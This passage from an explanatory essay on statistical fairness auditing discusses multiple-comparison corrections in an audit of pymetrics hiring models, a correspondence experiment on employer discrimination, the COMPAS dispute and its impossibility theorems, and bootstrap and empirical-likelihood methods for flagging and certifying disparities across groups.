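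US guidance favours the narrower view. The federal selection guidelines ask employers to keep adverse-impact information "for each job" (*Documentation of impact and validity evidence*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Favourable results for warehouse applicants at one company don't help someone applying for a finance job at another. New York's guidance, by contrast, appears to let auditors merge a vendor's data across positions and employers, and Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require a result for each position. They use the US standard partly as a benchmark, though. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, so many of these positions may lie outside US law.

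The 82 positions are 10.6% of the 772 that the researchers could test for Black applicants, and 4.7% of all 1,746. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, gives the 10.6% as a share of all jobs in the data. The 82 positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

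### What the correction removes

Testing four racial groups took 3,280 comparisons, and Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how many positions would reach a z of 1.96 by chance if every model treated all groups alike:

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction | Expected by chance alone |
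|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 19 to 48 |
| **Asian** | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 22 to 55 |
| **Hispanic** | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 19 to 47 |
| **White** | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 22 to 55 |

The lower estimate assumes the auditor chose the comparator in advance, which gives each group a 2.5% chance of a z that high in the unfavourable direction. The upper estimate assumes the comparator is whichever of four equally large groups did best, which raises the chance to about 6%. Both ignore the requirement that the ratio be below 0.8, so the true numbers would be lower.

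The correction removes 135 of the 274 findings, almost half. Most of the findings for Black and Asian applicants remain. Chance could explain nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants, and the correction removes all but six of them. White applicants had fewer findings than chance alone would produce, probably because they are usually the most-recommended group, which leaves the test nothing to compare them with.

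The remaining disparities are large. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at the top group's rate in the 82 positions, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward, an average gap of 29 percentage points. The average gap for Asian applicants in their 47 positions was 25 points. The 82 positions averaged about 490 Black applicants, and a 29-point gap between two groups of that size has a z of about 9, which would still be significant after any reasonable correction for multiple tests. Fewer than a quarter of the 82 positions account for 80% of the affected applications.

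Most of the other tested positions had far fewer Black applicants, about 170 on average, so the correction tends to keep findings from large positions and discard those from small ones. Suppose a model would recommend 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. With 200 White and 50 Black applicants, the uncorrected test detects this disparity about half the time. If the correction lowers the p-value threshold to around 0.005, the test detects it about one time in five, even though the model is just as harmful.

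Some of the 54 findings of disparity for Black applicants that the correction removed are therefore probably real. Even if all 772 positions were fair, chance would explain only 19 to 48 of the original 136 findings, leaving at least 88 to 117 real disparities. Since only 82 findings survived, the correction discarded at least 6 to 35 real ones, though nobody can tell from these data which ones.

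### How far to trust the 5% limit

Benjamini–Hochberg guarantees that the expected share of false findings is at most 5% only if the p-values are accurate. Picking the most-recommended group as the comparator after seeing the data makes them too small. With four groups, the effect is modest. Any of a group's three possible comparators could be ahead by luck, but the usual p-value counts gaps in both directions and only one matters here, so at strict thresholds the true probability is at most about 3/2 = 1.5 times the p-value. With eight groups, the factor is 7/2 = 3.5.

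The study's appendix happens to contain a test of this effect, because it repeats the analysis with race and sex combined. The recommendation rates hardly change, but the average impact ratios all fall:

| Group | Recommendation rate | Average impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **All Black applicants** | 52.5% | 0.839 |
| **Black women** | 53.0% | 0.803 |
| **Black men** | 52.0% | 0.808 |
| **All White applicants** | 58.3% | 0.962 |
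| **White women** | 58.2% | 0.908 |
| **White men** | 58.3% | 0.922 |

These ratios seem to be averages over positions, which is why the Black ratio is 0.839 here and 0.90 in the pooled data. Black women fare slightly better than Black applicants as a whole, yet have a lower ratio because they are compared with the best of eight groups instead of the best of four. Chance need not explain the whole drop, since some models may really favour one sex within a race. But an auditor could make this vendor look considerably worse just by splitting the groups more finely. Positions with adverse impact received 43.8% of applications from Black women and 35.4% of those from Black men, compared with 25.9% of those from all Black applicants.

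The guarantee also depends on which tests the auditor corrects together, and Bommasani and colleagues don't state in their appendix how they grouped theirs. They could have run one correction for each racial group or one for all 3,280 tests. If only the findings that survived counted towards the procedure, the six Hispanic findings among 748 tests would give a p-value threshold of 6/748 × 0.05 = 0.0004, and the 82 Black findings would give 0.0053. A single correction for all four races would give 0.0021, which is looser for Hispanic applicants and stricter for Black applicants. Including the tests by sex and by race and sex combined would bring the total to about 11,000 and change the threshold again. The real thresholds were probably looser than these, because significant gaps with ratios above 0.8 would also count.

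The researchers appear to have corrected the p-values first and then dropped the milder gaps, keeping only findings with a ratio below 0.8. The 5% limit applies to the full list of significant findings, and the share of false ones can be higher among those kept. For example, 100 significant findings might include five false ones. The filter would remove 60 of the real findings if they came from large positions with ratios above 0.8. It would keep all five false findings if they came from small positions, where only a large gap can be significant. Five of the remaining 40 findings, or 12.5%, would then be false. The filter could also lower the share by removing small chance gaps at large positions.

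Even with perfect p-values, the procedure tests whether a gap is zero, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. A position with a true ratio of 0.85 can have an observed ratio of 0.75 and count as a correct finding. Tang and colleagues' method, which tests against a tolerance, would address this directly.

The tests are not independent either. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, 42 of which served more than one employer, so a fault in one model can appear as several findings. pymetrics also stores each applicant's gameplay for 330 days and reuses it for later applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. Grouping the data by model would give a better count of separate faults and more power to detect each one.

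None of this casts much doubt on the main finding, since the gaps in the largest affected positions are too big for any of these problems to explain. The exact count of 82 and the six Hispanic and four White findings are less certain.

### Applicants of unknown race

Only 40% of applicants reported their race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. About half the positions were not in the racial analysis. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess the missing information and had no names to guess from.

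They expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not count everyone who applied to the affected positions and could not test positions with too little data. That is reasonable for the totals, since any unmeasured harm adds to them. But the percentages aren't necessarily too low. If people who disclose their race fare differently from people who don't, the measured gap at a position could be too large or too small.

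For an individual position, the uncertainty can be very large. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 report their race, including 40 Black applicants, 18 of whom are recommended. If we calculate limits as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits, the true recommendation rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 3% to 97%. Such extremes are implausible, but the data alone can't rule them out.

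### The vendor's earlier results

Researchers from pymetrics had published a pooled analysis and found no disparity that would prompt legal scrutiny. The company also tries to remove bias from each model before use, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had built this constraint into the seven models they inspected. A model can pass such a check and still produce a disparity later, because a job's applicants may differ from the people in the vendor's test data. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say whether this happened.

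Bana's guess, she told Smith, is that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and she notes that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line. She adds that the models are trained on data from each client's current employees, who are probably not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either idea, and it does not measure how well applicants would have done the job or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employer equally well. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer acted illegally.

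Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment. Under the data agreement, pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and remove confidential information, but no veto. It could also begin fixing any problems and have the researchers document its efforts in the paper, but the paper mentions no such efforts.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana says that legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". But an employer that relied on the pooled analysis would not have learned whether its own position was one of the 82.

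### Leads for an enforcement agency

In a footnote, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that their uncorrected results "may be equally relevant" to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate employers whose positions have adverse impact. They are right as long as the agency treats a result as a lead and not as proof, because an investigator who picks the worst-looking of 772 positions has in effect made 772 comparisons.

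The 136 uncorrected findings for Black applicants are a good list of leads. On the rough estimates above, about 65% to 86% of them reflect real disparities, and an agency that used only the corrected list would ignore 54 positions, many of them small. The 46 uncorrected findings for Hispanic applicants, made at the same significance level, are much weaker leads because chance could account for all of them. Sorting the leads by p-value and number of applicants affected would help an agency decide where to start.

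It could then check them on new data. More people apply every year, and an automated screener, unlike a human recruiter, can also be run on a larger pool of applicants. A pymetrics model always gives the same output for the same gameplay, so Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 1,000 past applicants through 495 models and obtained results for 939 of them. An agency with the power to demand this could run thousands of Black and White applicants through the model behind a position that had drawn only 30 people. The legal question is about the people who actually applied for the job, who may differ from that larger pool, but the results would show whether the model itself tends to favour one group.

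### An experiment on 108 employers

Economists faced the same problem of many comparisons when they tried to work out which large companies discriminate. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other.

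Because the researchers assigned the names at random, any difference beyond chance was due to how employers reacted to the names. The pymetrics data can't support that conclusion, since applicants of different races may have played the games differently. The researchers also chose the comparison group in advance. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points on average.

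Kline and colleagues then tested each company for discrimination against Black names. At a significance level of 0.05, 31 of the 108 companies had a significant result, while chance alone would produce about five. To limit the false discovery rate to 5%, they used the statistician John Storey's method. It is less strict than Benjamini–Hochberg because it uses the data to estimate how many companies could be fair, rather than allowing for the possibility that all 108 are.

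The estimate uses the large p-values. Fair companies have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 45% of them should have one above 0.55. If all 108 companies were fair, that would be about 49 companies, but the actual number was 19. Nineteen is 45% of about 42, so at most about 42 companies, or 39%, appear to be fair. The expected share of false findings among companies with a p-value no higher than p, known as the q-value, is then

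q = (p × 0.39 × 108) / (number of companies with a p-value of p or less)

The company with the 23rd smallest p-value, 0.0257, has a q-value of (0.0257 × 0.39 × 108)/23 = 0.047. The next company's q-value exceeds 0.05, so Storey's method identifies 23 companies, of which about one is probably a false finding. Benjamini–Hochberg would identify 15 from the same p-values. Bommasani and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg, so Storey's method might have recovered some of the findings they lost.

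The count of 23 companies with a q-value of 0.05 or less also depended on other choices. Kline and colleagues tested only for discrimination against Black names, after finding that their data were consistent with no company favouring Black names. Testing for gaps in either direction reduced the count to 8. Calculating the p-values by reshuffling the names within each pair raised it from 23 to 35. Changing the estimate of how many companies were fair made little difference, and even a very cautious estimate left 20.

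Kline and colleagues' results for sex show again why a gap that loses significance after correction is not evidence of fairness. Fourteen companies had significant gaps between male and female names, but only one gap remained significant after the correction, at a clothing retailer that favoured women. Yet the gaps varied more from company to company for sex than for race, and other tests decisively rejected the hypothesis that all the companies treated the sexes alike. They estimate that at least 17% of the companies, or about 18, discriminate by sex.

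Bommasani and colleagues learned more by splitting their data into positions, while Kline and colleagues did so by combining up to 125 jobs at each company. Each job received at most eight applications, too few to draw conclusions about that job alone. Combining jobs worked because companies were fairly consistent. Estimates from the first three waves of applications had a correlation of 0.7 with the underlying gaps in the last two, so the findings held up on new data. Kline and colleagues also calculated that there was discrimination against Black names in at least 7% of all the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues cite this figure beside their own 10.6%, but the 7% is a minimum, and the two studies measure different things.

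For each company, they also calculated a best estimate that pulls noisy results towards the overall pattern. One clothing retailer had an observed gap of 7.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5, and a best estimate of 4.5 points. This adjustment matters whenever an auditor picks the worst results from a long list, because chance has usually exaggerated them. Chance has probably also exaggerated the worst results among the smaller positions in the pymetrics data.

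An agency that wants to reduce the most harm should start with the companies that have the largest estimated gaps, while one that wants to avoid investigating innocent companies should use q-values, especially when it doesn't know how many companies are fair. In this experiment the choice made little difference. The 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) had already proposed choosing which employers to investigate by the estimated probability that each one discriminates.

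The 2022 article listed the 23 companies by industry and withheld their names. They included six of the experiment's eight car dealers and car-service companies. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 of the companies and announced that they would publish the names after peer review. Their method tends to rank one company below another only when that order is at least 80% certain, and to give both the same grade otherwise. It produced four grades, with five companies in the worst and 11 in the best. The five in the worst grade contacted White applicants 22% more often than Black applicants. The grades have about a 5% chance of putting two randomly chosen companies in the wrong order.

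## COMPAS: conflicting fairness measures and an audit of 58 groups

Hiring audits mostly compare selection rates, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. When a score predicts crime, an auditor can check the predictions against later records and also compare how often the score is wrong for each group. This adds several measures to choose from. In the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness, two sides chose different measures and reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

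The company Northpointe sells COMPAS, software that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest as reoffending. The results for the two largest racial groups were:

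| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of people** | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| **Reoffended within two years** | 51% | 39% |
| **Marked higher risk, among those who did not reoffend** | 45% | 23% |
| **Marked low risk, among those who reoffended** | 28% | 48% |
| **Reoffended, among those marked higher risk** | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that a fair label should mean the same thing for both races. COMPAS roughly meets that standard, since about six in ten reoffended among both Black and White defendants labeled higher risk.

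Chance can't explain this dispute, because the gap in the third row has a z of about 13 and would remain significant after correction for any realistic number of comparisons. The gap in the last row has a z of about 2, which is borderline significant even without a correction.

### How base rates force a gap

The two verdicts are connected by simple arithmetic, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in a group:

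- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people marked high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score marks low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score marks high risk.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes Np(1 − FNR) correct warnings. For each correct warning there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.6 means two wrong warnings for every three correct ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong warnings. Dividing by N(1 − p), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

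FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, a thousand people in each group would fare as follows:

| Base rate | Reoffenders | Correct warnings | Wrong warnings | Non-reoffenders | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 120 | 700 | 17% |
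| 40% | 400 | 240 | 160 | 600 | 27% |
| 50% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 500 | 40% |

The score is equally reliable in all three groups by Northpointe's standard, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in the last group as in the first.

The same arithmetic explains much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. With their actual base rate of 51% but the PPV and FNR of White defendants, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for White defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, and using their actual FNR raises the rate to 53%. The PPV for Black defendants was slightly higher, and using that too lowers the rate to the actual 45%.

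Northpointe could have removed this gap only by creating a different one. Chouldechova calculated that if Black and White defendants had the same PPV and the same false positive rate, the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Alternatively, Northpointe could equalise both error rates at the levels for White defendants and let the PPVs differ. The formula implies that 70% of Black defendants marked higher risk would then reoffend, compared with 59% of White defendants, so the same label would mean a greater risk for a Black defendant.

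### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's result concerns a yes-or-no label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar one for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in a group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
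- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in each group.

The theorem states that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

To see why, suppose all three conditions hold, and let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The two balance conditions make x and y the same in every group, so the base rate must be the same too. The division fails only if x = 1. In that case y = 0, so every reoffender has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of zero.

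The second exception, equal base rates, is also of little practical use. Giving everybody the same score can then meet all three conditions, but it doesn't help anyone make a decision. A more informative score may exist, but the theorem does not guarantee one. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates the probabilities in her head.

### The consequence for an audit of many groups

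In an audit of dozens of groups, some base rates will almost certainly differ, and when they do, at least one fairness measure must differ too. Amsterdam faced the same conflict with a model for welfare fraud. The size of the disparity depends on the base rates, and even a modest difference between them can produce a noticeable disparity. Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in every group. A group with a base rate of 40% then has a false positive rate of 27%, and any group with a base rate above about 44% has a false positive rate more than five percentage points higher.

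More data makes such a finding more likely. With 100 people in each of two groups, whose base rates are 40% and 50%, the gap in false positive rates has a p-value of about 0.14. With 1,000 people in each, the p-value is about 0.000003. The Bonferroni threshold for 58 comparisons is 0.0009, so the correction would not remove the finding.

Adjusting the score to give every group equal error rates becomes harder as the number of groups grows. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical survey with six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations, which makes 2,520 combinations. Each combination adds a constraint on the model, and with enough constraints there may be no good solution, or no solution at all. The paper also notes that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop dividing people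 into smaller groups.

### Approximate fairness

One reply to these theorems is that nobody needs exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that small departures from their conditions don't help much, because a score that nearly meets all three must come close to one of the two exceptions. Their statement leaves open how close, however. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound that an auditor can calculate. For a calibrated score, it takes this form:

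(gap in base rates) × (average distance between score and outcome) ≤ weighted average of the two balance gaps

The outcome is 1 for people who reoffend and 0 for others. A balance gap is the difference between two groups' average scores, either among reoffenders or among non-reoffenders. In Broward County, the groups' base rates differed by 12 percentage points. If scores differ from outcomes by 0.4 on average, the two balance gaps must average at least 0.12 × 0.4, or about five percentage points. A regulator who tolerates five-point gaps might therefore accept a calibrated score, even though the gaps cannot both be zero.

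The choice of measures also matters. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) analyzes overall accuracy and the two error rates. If two groups with different base rates must match exactly on all three, the false positive rate must equal the false negative rate. If the groups may differ by up to γ on each measure, the false positive and false negative rates can be as far apart as 2γ divided by the gap in base rates. With γ at five percentage points and base rates 12 points apart, these two rates can differ by up to 83 points, so the requirement rules out hardly any combination of error rates.

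Northpointe's measure, the PPV, is more demanding, but Chouldechova's formula leaves some room there too. For example, COMPAS could have had these rates with the recorded base rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 36% | 30% | 6 points |
| **False negative rate** | 42% | 36% | 6 points |
| **PPV** | 63% | 58% | 5 points |

The actual gaps were 21, 20 and 4 points. The smaller gaps are possible under the formula, though a real score may not be accurate enough to achieve them. Northpointe would probably also have to use a different cut-off for each race, so two people with the same score could get different labels.

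This reply is persuasive for two groups with moderately different base rates but weaker for an audit of many groups. Suppose a score has a false positive rate of 33% and a false negative rate of 39% in every group, the averages of the rates in the table above. The PPV then differs by about 12 points between groups with base rates of 39% and 51%, and by about 29 points between groups with base rates of 30% and 60%. A much more accurate score would narrow both gaps. But a longer list of groups is likely to include more extreme base rates, so a tolerance that works for two races may be too strict once the auditor adds age and sex.

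### Choosing the measure by the decision

Another reply is that an auditor should choose the measure that matches the harm. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which the PPV estimates. Northpointe maintained that COMPAS serves judges well because it is informative and classifies Black and White defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica replied that COMPAS looks very different to a defendant wrongly labeled high risk, who cares about the false positive rate.

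Chouldechova shows how the error rate turns into a penalty. Suppose defendants with a high-risk label get the longest sentence in a permitted range and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the average sentences of Black and White defendants is then

(longest − shortest) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for White defendants)

For a range of 12 to 24 months and the rates in Broward County, that comes to 12 × 0.214, or about two and a half months. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. In that case a high-risk label is a benefit, and the people with the most cause to complain are those who needed help but got a low score.

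Choosing one measure in advance also reduces the number of comparisons. An audit of 58 groups makes 174 comparisons with three measures and 58 with one. But *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a study with only one measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners most need to see. A sensible compromise is to name one measure for the formal test before looking at the data, and to report the results for the others beside it.

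### Doubt about the recorded base rates

The theorems take base rates as given, but the records show arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, its recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's.

This can make a score that is equally accurate for two groups look biased. Suppose half the people in each group reoffend, and in both groups the score marks 60% of reoffenders and 40% of non-reoffenders as high risk. The true PPV is 60% for both. If police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates are 40% and 30%, and the recorded PPVs are 48% and 36%. An auditor would report a 12-point gap that comes entirely from policing, and a larger sample would only make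 the auditor more confident in it. In other circumstances, unequal policing could hide a real disparity.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a separate problem with ProPublica's dataset, which includes too many reoffenders because of an error in how ProPublica assembled it. The two-year reoffending rate is 45.1% in the dataset and 36.2% after a correction. The error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but it does inflate the PPV. With the same error rates and the corrected reoffending rate, Chouldechova's formula gives an overall PPV of about 52% instead of 61%. The lower PPV weakens Northpointe's claim about how informative the score is, though it doesn't by itself create or remove a gap between the races.

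A developer also can't fix the problem by resampling the data until the recorded base rates are equal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who did this with hiring data. Their model appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked it against data from an audit study.

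### Multicalibration

If equal error rates are impossible, a developer can still try to make the score accurate for every group. A score that is right on average for a large group may be wrong for identifiable people within it. Suppose 20% of people in one half of a group reoffend, and 60% in the other half. A score of 40% for everybody is calibrated for the whole group, but it is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

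*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. For every group G on a list and every score v, the condition is

|share of people in G with score v who reoffend − v| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. The formal definition leaves out groups below a minimum size. In the example above, a multicalibrated score has to give the two halves 20% and 60%, provided both are on the list. This makes the score fairer and more accurate at the same time.

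It does not equalise error rates, because a calibrated score has to be higher on average in a group with a higher base rate. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people. In each, everybody has a true risk of either 20% or 60%, and the score gives the true risk exactly. A court treats a score above 50% as high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **People with a 20% risk** | 500 | 250 |
| **People with a 60% risk** | 500 | 750 |
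| **Base rate** | 40% | 50% |
| **PPV** | 60% | 60% |
| **False positive rate** | 33% | 60% |
| **False negative rate** | 25% | 10% |

No score using this information could be better calibrated, yet the false positive rates are still 27 points apart. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't resolve the conflict. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves that a score that is nearly calibrated and has nearly equal rates of both kinds of error across groups must be nearly perfect.

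An audit for multicalibration also makes more comparisons because it tests each group at each score, so 58 groups and ten scores require 580 comparisons. A common measure of multicalibration error weights each group's error by the group's share of the data. Like Kearns and colleagues' method, this can hide large errors in small groups, so *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the largest unweighted error in any group. That protects small groups better, but the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the true error.

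### How to flag groups

ProPublica's dispute with Northpointe was mostly about two races. Cherian and Candès applied both flagging and certifying to COMPAS data on 6,781 people. They divided the defendants by race, sex, age and every combination of these, which they count as 58 groups in one place and 48 in another.

For flagging, they asked which groups had a false positive rate more than five points above the average for all defendants. Comparing each group with the average avoids the problem in New York's audits, where luck decides which group sets the standard. The procedure has five steps:

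1. Use the bootstrap to draw many new samples of 6,781 people from the data, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. In each new sample, recalculate how far every group's false positive rate is from the average, and record how much this differs from the original result.
3. For each group, take the median size of these differences and divide it by 0.67. That gives a standard error, because half of the values on a bell curve lie within 0.67 standard errors of the centre.
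4. Subtract the five-point tolerance from the group's original disparity, divide by the standard error, and convert the result to a one-sided p-value.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the p-values, with a false discovery rate of 10%.

In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 44.8% for Black defendants and 32.3% for everybody, a disparity of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 0.8. That exceeds the tolerance by more than nine standard errors, so the audit is certain to flag the group. A group with only 40 non-reoffenders and a false positive rate of 47% has a larger disparity, about 15 points, but its standard error is about 8 and its p-value is roughly 0.1. Even if 20 other groups qualified for a flag, the threshold would be 21/58 × 0.10 = 0.036, so the audit would not flag this group.

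The groups overlap, but the original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumed independent tests. Cherian and Candès prove that in large samples the 10% limit also holds for overlapping groups, as long as the measure has only two values for each person, such as a high-risk label or none. Their proof assumes that the auditor knows the average rate exactly, but in practice the auditor has to estimate it. When they tested the method on census data with estimated averages, the share of false flags stayed well below 10%, partly because few groups have a true disparity exactly at the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

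### The groups with flags

The method traced the high false positive rate among Black defendants to the younger ones. It also flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, whatever their race or sex. This pattern had received little attention in the public debate about race, although ProPublica had found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, even after adjusting for prior crimes, later reoffending, race and sex.

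The flags do not show why the rates are high. If young defendants reoffend more often, Chouldechova's formula implies that they would have a high false positive rate even under a score with the same PPV and false negative rate at every age. To distinguish the effect of more frequent reoffending from a fault in the score, an auditor also has to check calibration.

Cherian and Candès therefore ran a second audit, for groups whose PPV was at least five points below average. They flagged three groups: women, women under 25, and White women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags could reflect one underlying problem. ProPublica had found the same disparity with a simpler comparison. Among people with a high score, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who assumes a high score means the same risk for both sexes will overestimate women's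 risk of reoffending.

These results illustrate why Cherian and Candès hold that locating severe disparities matters more than establishing that one exists. With so many groups, some disparity is nearly certain, so a court learns almost nothing from being told that COMPAS has one somewhere, and can't act on it. It can act on the finding that high scores overstate the risk for women, because Northpointe offers a separate test for women, which Broward County was not using.

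### Bounds that hold for every group

Cherian and Candès want stricter protection for certificates than for flags, so they calculate a limit for each group's disparity such that there is a chosen probability, such as 90%, that all the limits are correct at once.

They start with the same resampling. In each new sample, they record only the largest change in any group's disparity from its original value. The 90th percentile of these changes is the margin of error, and each group's lower limit is its original disparity minus that margin. If the bootstrap imitates real sampling well, there is a 90% chance that the largest error in any group is within the margin and all the lower limits are therefore correct. Resampling keeps each person in all of their groups, so the margin accounts for the overlap between groups and can be narrower than a Bonferroni correction would make it.

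In this simple form, the smallest groups would nearly always have the largest movement, and their noise would widen the margin for every group. Cherian and Candès prevent this by scaling each movement by the size of the group, so larger groups get narrower margins. In simulations, limits that should hold in 90% of trials held in 82% to 84% with 100 observations and in 88% to 91% with 1,600, so the stated 90% is somewhat too high for small audits.

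If the auditor wants a simple certificate that a disparity is within a tolerance, they start by assuming that it exceeds the tolerance and issue the certificate only if the data give enough evidence against that assumption. A group with too few people gets no certificate, which is appropriate because the auditor knows little about it.

Cherian and Candès needed only one comparison to test the claim at the centre of the original dispute. They certified with 90% confidence that Black defendants with a higher-risk label were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than White defendants with the same label. That supports Northpointe's claim that the label did not overstate the risk for Black defendants relative to White ones, as far as arrests can measure it. When they extended the analysis to all combinations of race, sex and age, parity held for several groups of Black defendants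 but not all. Young men tended to have a higher PPV than White defendants overall.

### Audits without resampling

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with a method called empirical likelihood. The auditor gives every person in the data equal weight, then calculates how much the weights would have to change for the group's disparity to equal some other value, such as zero. That value is implausible if it requires very unequal weights. The auditor converts the amount of change into a p-value with a standard formula, the chi-squared distribution, instead of drawing thousands of new samples.

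*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* compares empirical likelihood with the bootstrap in simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 observations and up to ten separate groups. The 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of runs with empirical likelihood and in 89% to 93% with the bootstrap. One simulation with 4,000 observations and five groups took 41 minutes with the bootstrap, six minutes with empirical likelihood, and about one second with a simplified version of empirical likelihood. The simplified version was less accurate with ten groups, where its regions contained the true disparities in as few as 91% of runs in the smaller samples. None of the simulations came close to testing 58 overlapping groups.

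The paper's use of the word "certificate" is a problem because its procedure certifies a model as fair whenever the data are compatible with zero disparity. A very small sample will usually meet that condition, so a vendor could obtain a certificate by supplying one. Cherian and Candès instead require evidence that a model is fair before certifying it.

Tang and colleagues partly address this by certifying violations instead of fairness. On COMPAS, they report a 90% lower limit of 2.51 points for the difference in PPV between Black and White defendants, and they present this as stronger than the earlier 1.87. The improvement is doubtful because their theory requires the error in the comparison rate to be negligible, and the White PPV of 59% comes from only 854 people. An ordinary calculation from ProPublica's table that treats this rate as exact gives a standard error of 1.04 points and the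 same limit, 3.84 − 1.28 × 1.04 = 2.51. Allowing for chance in the White rate as well lowers the limit to about 1.3 points. The bootstrap includes this error because it recalculates the White rate in every new sample, although Cherian and Candès used a somewhat different selection of defendants.

The same issue affects *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, which reports a statistically significant difference with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points. Including both sources of error widens the interval to between about zero and 7.7 points.

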